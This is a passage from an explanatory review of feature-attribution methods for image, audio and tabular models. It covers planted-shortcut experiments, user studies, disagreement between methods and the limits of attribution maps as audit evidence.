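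A network might also use something that the map correctly highlights but the expert's tracing leaves out. Han and Kim therefore replaced the highlighted region outside the ventricle as well. In only 3.3% of cases for VideoMAE and 4.8% for R(2+1)D, replacing that region affected the prediction when replacing the ventricle did not. In 62% of VideoMAE's cases, neither replacement affected the prediction, but the maps for those cases overlapped the ventricle 3.39 times as much as expected by chance.

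| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle ÷ chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle ÷ control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither region matters | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases ÷ chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The AUC in the last row measures how well overlap identifies the cases in which the network depends most on the ventricle. Guessing would give 0.5, so a high overlap is no evidence that VideoMAE depends heavily on the ventricle in a particular case, and only weak evidence that R(2+1)D does. R(2+1)D's overlap was higher in children than in adults, but its relative dependence on the ventricle was lower.

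Because the replacement pixels are random, Han and Kim checked how far the results depended on the draw. They ran two independent batches of three replacements per case. If $A$ and $B$ are a case's average effects in the two batches, the reliability is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}\big((A+B)/2\big)},$$

which is 1 if the batches agree perfectly. It came to between 0.90 and 0.98, so noise from the random pixels explains little of the difference between cases.

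The number of frames replaced made a much larger difference. Replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames gave the twofold effect. When Han and Kim replaced it only in the two frames of each video where the expert had traced it, the effect on VideoMAE was 0.95 times that of the control, and in 95% of cases neither region mattered. The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, so it would be wrong to conclude from this result that VideoMAE does not use it at all.

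Some of the 62% may be cases of redundancy, because Han and Kim replaced the two regions separately. They also acknowledge that the surrounding heart muscle could carry the same information as the ventricle.

Their figure of 3.55 times chance for VideoMAE is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The overlaps they list for its three training runs average 0.497, which is 3.0 times the chance level they give for adults (0.164). If the ratio is 3.0, the networks' overlaps would differ by about 39%, still far less than the threefold difference in dependence.

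### Planted shortcuts

Other researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether attributions reveal it. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut.

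They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks only the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although both had done very well under ROAR. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 in a second comparison, but its ideal map was partly based on each method's own map of an empty background.

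Finding a shortcut is harder if nobody suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class. They compared these networks with normal ones that switched less than 10% of the time.

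The table shows how closely the maps of images with a tag resembled a map that highlights only the tag.

| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

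The methods highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network did not rely on it as when it did. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the normal network's maps resembled the tag-only map more closely than the tag-reliant network's maps did. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images of hands, maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except Guided Backprop, where it was 0.75. The researchers conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. But by their own rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the tag, because two normal networks might also produce different maps.

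Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether such differences contain usable information. Using images of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, for each of three signals. They then trained a classifier to identify which kind of network had produced an attribution map, and tested it on maps from networks left out of its training. The classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. For images of the affected class that did not contain the signal, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

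So the maps contained information about the shortcut, often in a form people could not see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as having or lacking that shortcut, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would have no such examples.

Attribution works better when the shortcut is confined to one part of the input and the method tests that part by removing it. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that a network would use them to recognise emotions. A method that masks parts of the recording located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. It also gave a cough some importance in a network trained on clean recordings, which the researchers consider reasonable because an unfamiliar sound can affect the output.

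### A shortcut that attribution located and an intervention confirmed

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Nearly all the blond people in its training data were women, and nearly all the others were men. In a balanced test, the network was 20.8% accurate on the combination of hair colour and gender where it did worst.

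To find out which parts of the photographs were responsible, they divided the images into blocks and ranked the blocks by average attribution. They did the same for a network trained on balanced data and for one trained to recognise gender. The first network's ranking resembled the gender network's even after they accounted for what both shared with the balanced network (a partial correlation of 0.96). The blocks responsible for this resemblance were mostly in the lower face.

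Achara and colleagues then reweighted the network's blocks, weakening those linked to gender and strengthening those linked to hair. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 74.8%. When they applied the same weights in the wrong places, accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the gain depended on where the weights were applied.

This is strong evidence that attribution found regions responsible for the fault, although the intervention did more than remove them. To use the method, someone must also already suspect gender and have labels for it. The method helped less with a second network, where accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays with a planted link between sex and disease, accuracy for that group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with one network and fell slightly with the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of disease appear in different places on different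 X-rays, so fixed weights cannot target them well.

### Whether attributions help people

In the bird-and-dog study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend each classifier for sale. With the gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for a classifier that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds highlighted unexpected places, but some still recommended it. They rejected a classifier trained on mislabelled images more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

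In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants rated classifiers on the same scale. One group saw only the predictions, and the researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Aid | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
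| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Attribution maps made people doubt the classifier more, but not enough to reject it. Only participants who had received a warning and saw the importance of named concepts, such as "tag", rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which attribution maps were no more effective than showing people similar training images.

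Researchers have tested whether attribution maps help doctors beyond the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

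Results for skin cancer are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised doctors' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, from 2025, reports that adding explanations to predictions raised accuracy slightly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of its 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations in both studies imitate a dermatologist's reasoning, so neither study tests attribution maps alone.

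Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people benefit more from more faithful maps, using 200 participants and a simulated classifier. Each participant saw wavy curves whose class depended on whether a hidden stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap covered that stretch completely or was shifted to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 new curves.

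| Correctness of the heatmap | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of participants | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were clearly less accurate when heatmap correctness was 70% than when it was 85%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern that the classifier used. Making a fairly faithful map slightly more faithful may therefore help users very little.

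The heatmaps showed participants where to look but left them to work out what to look for. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes the same explanation for why attribution maps failed to help people with photographs. When the highlighted regions of different classes looked alike, the maps did not help people understand the model, however faithful the maps were.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did so and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. All but one said the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods.

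Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, on news articles, photographs and two tables of data. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where for most pairs fewer than 10% of the top 11 words appeared in the same position in both rankings.

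That last measure is strict. The rankings A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A contain the same five features but have none in the same position. Results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7% of the disagreements that involved that method. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

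Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to choose, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The sample is very small, but few practitioners seem to check competing explanations against the model. Choosing by intuition is risky in an audit, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected shortcut will look wrong.

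Sarpong and Commey object that many of these disagreements are not contradictions. In the earlier OR example, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients gave different scores, but both were correct. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that the methods explain the same output and the same features, then that they use the same baseline and fill in absent features the same way. The next step is to measure each method's approximation error by running it with more samples. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks.

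*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents another approach, which is to train models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This may spare practitioners from having to choose between methods, but methods that agree can still all be wrong about what the model depends on.

### Attributions as audit evidence

An auditor who inspects only a few saliency maps can easily miss a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a shortcut may occur rarely, and that single maps may not reveal it even when a model uses it consistently. Combining maps from many images exposed shortcuts that had hardly any effect on accuracy. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced predictions back to regions of particular training images. They report that this revealed shortcuts,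 based on small patches, that ordinary attribution had missed.

Developers can also build models whose attributions hide a feature they use, so a clean attribution does not clear a model.

Even an accurate attribution score may not measure what an auditor needs to know. If a lender's model never receives an applicant's race, the fitted function does not depend on race, and any attribution score for it would be zero. The model's decisions can still differ between racial groups, because other features, such as the applicant's postcode, may be correlated with race. To check for demographic parity, an auditor has to compare decisions across groups, which requires no attribution method.
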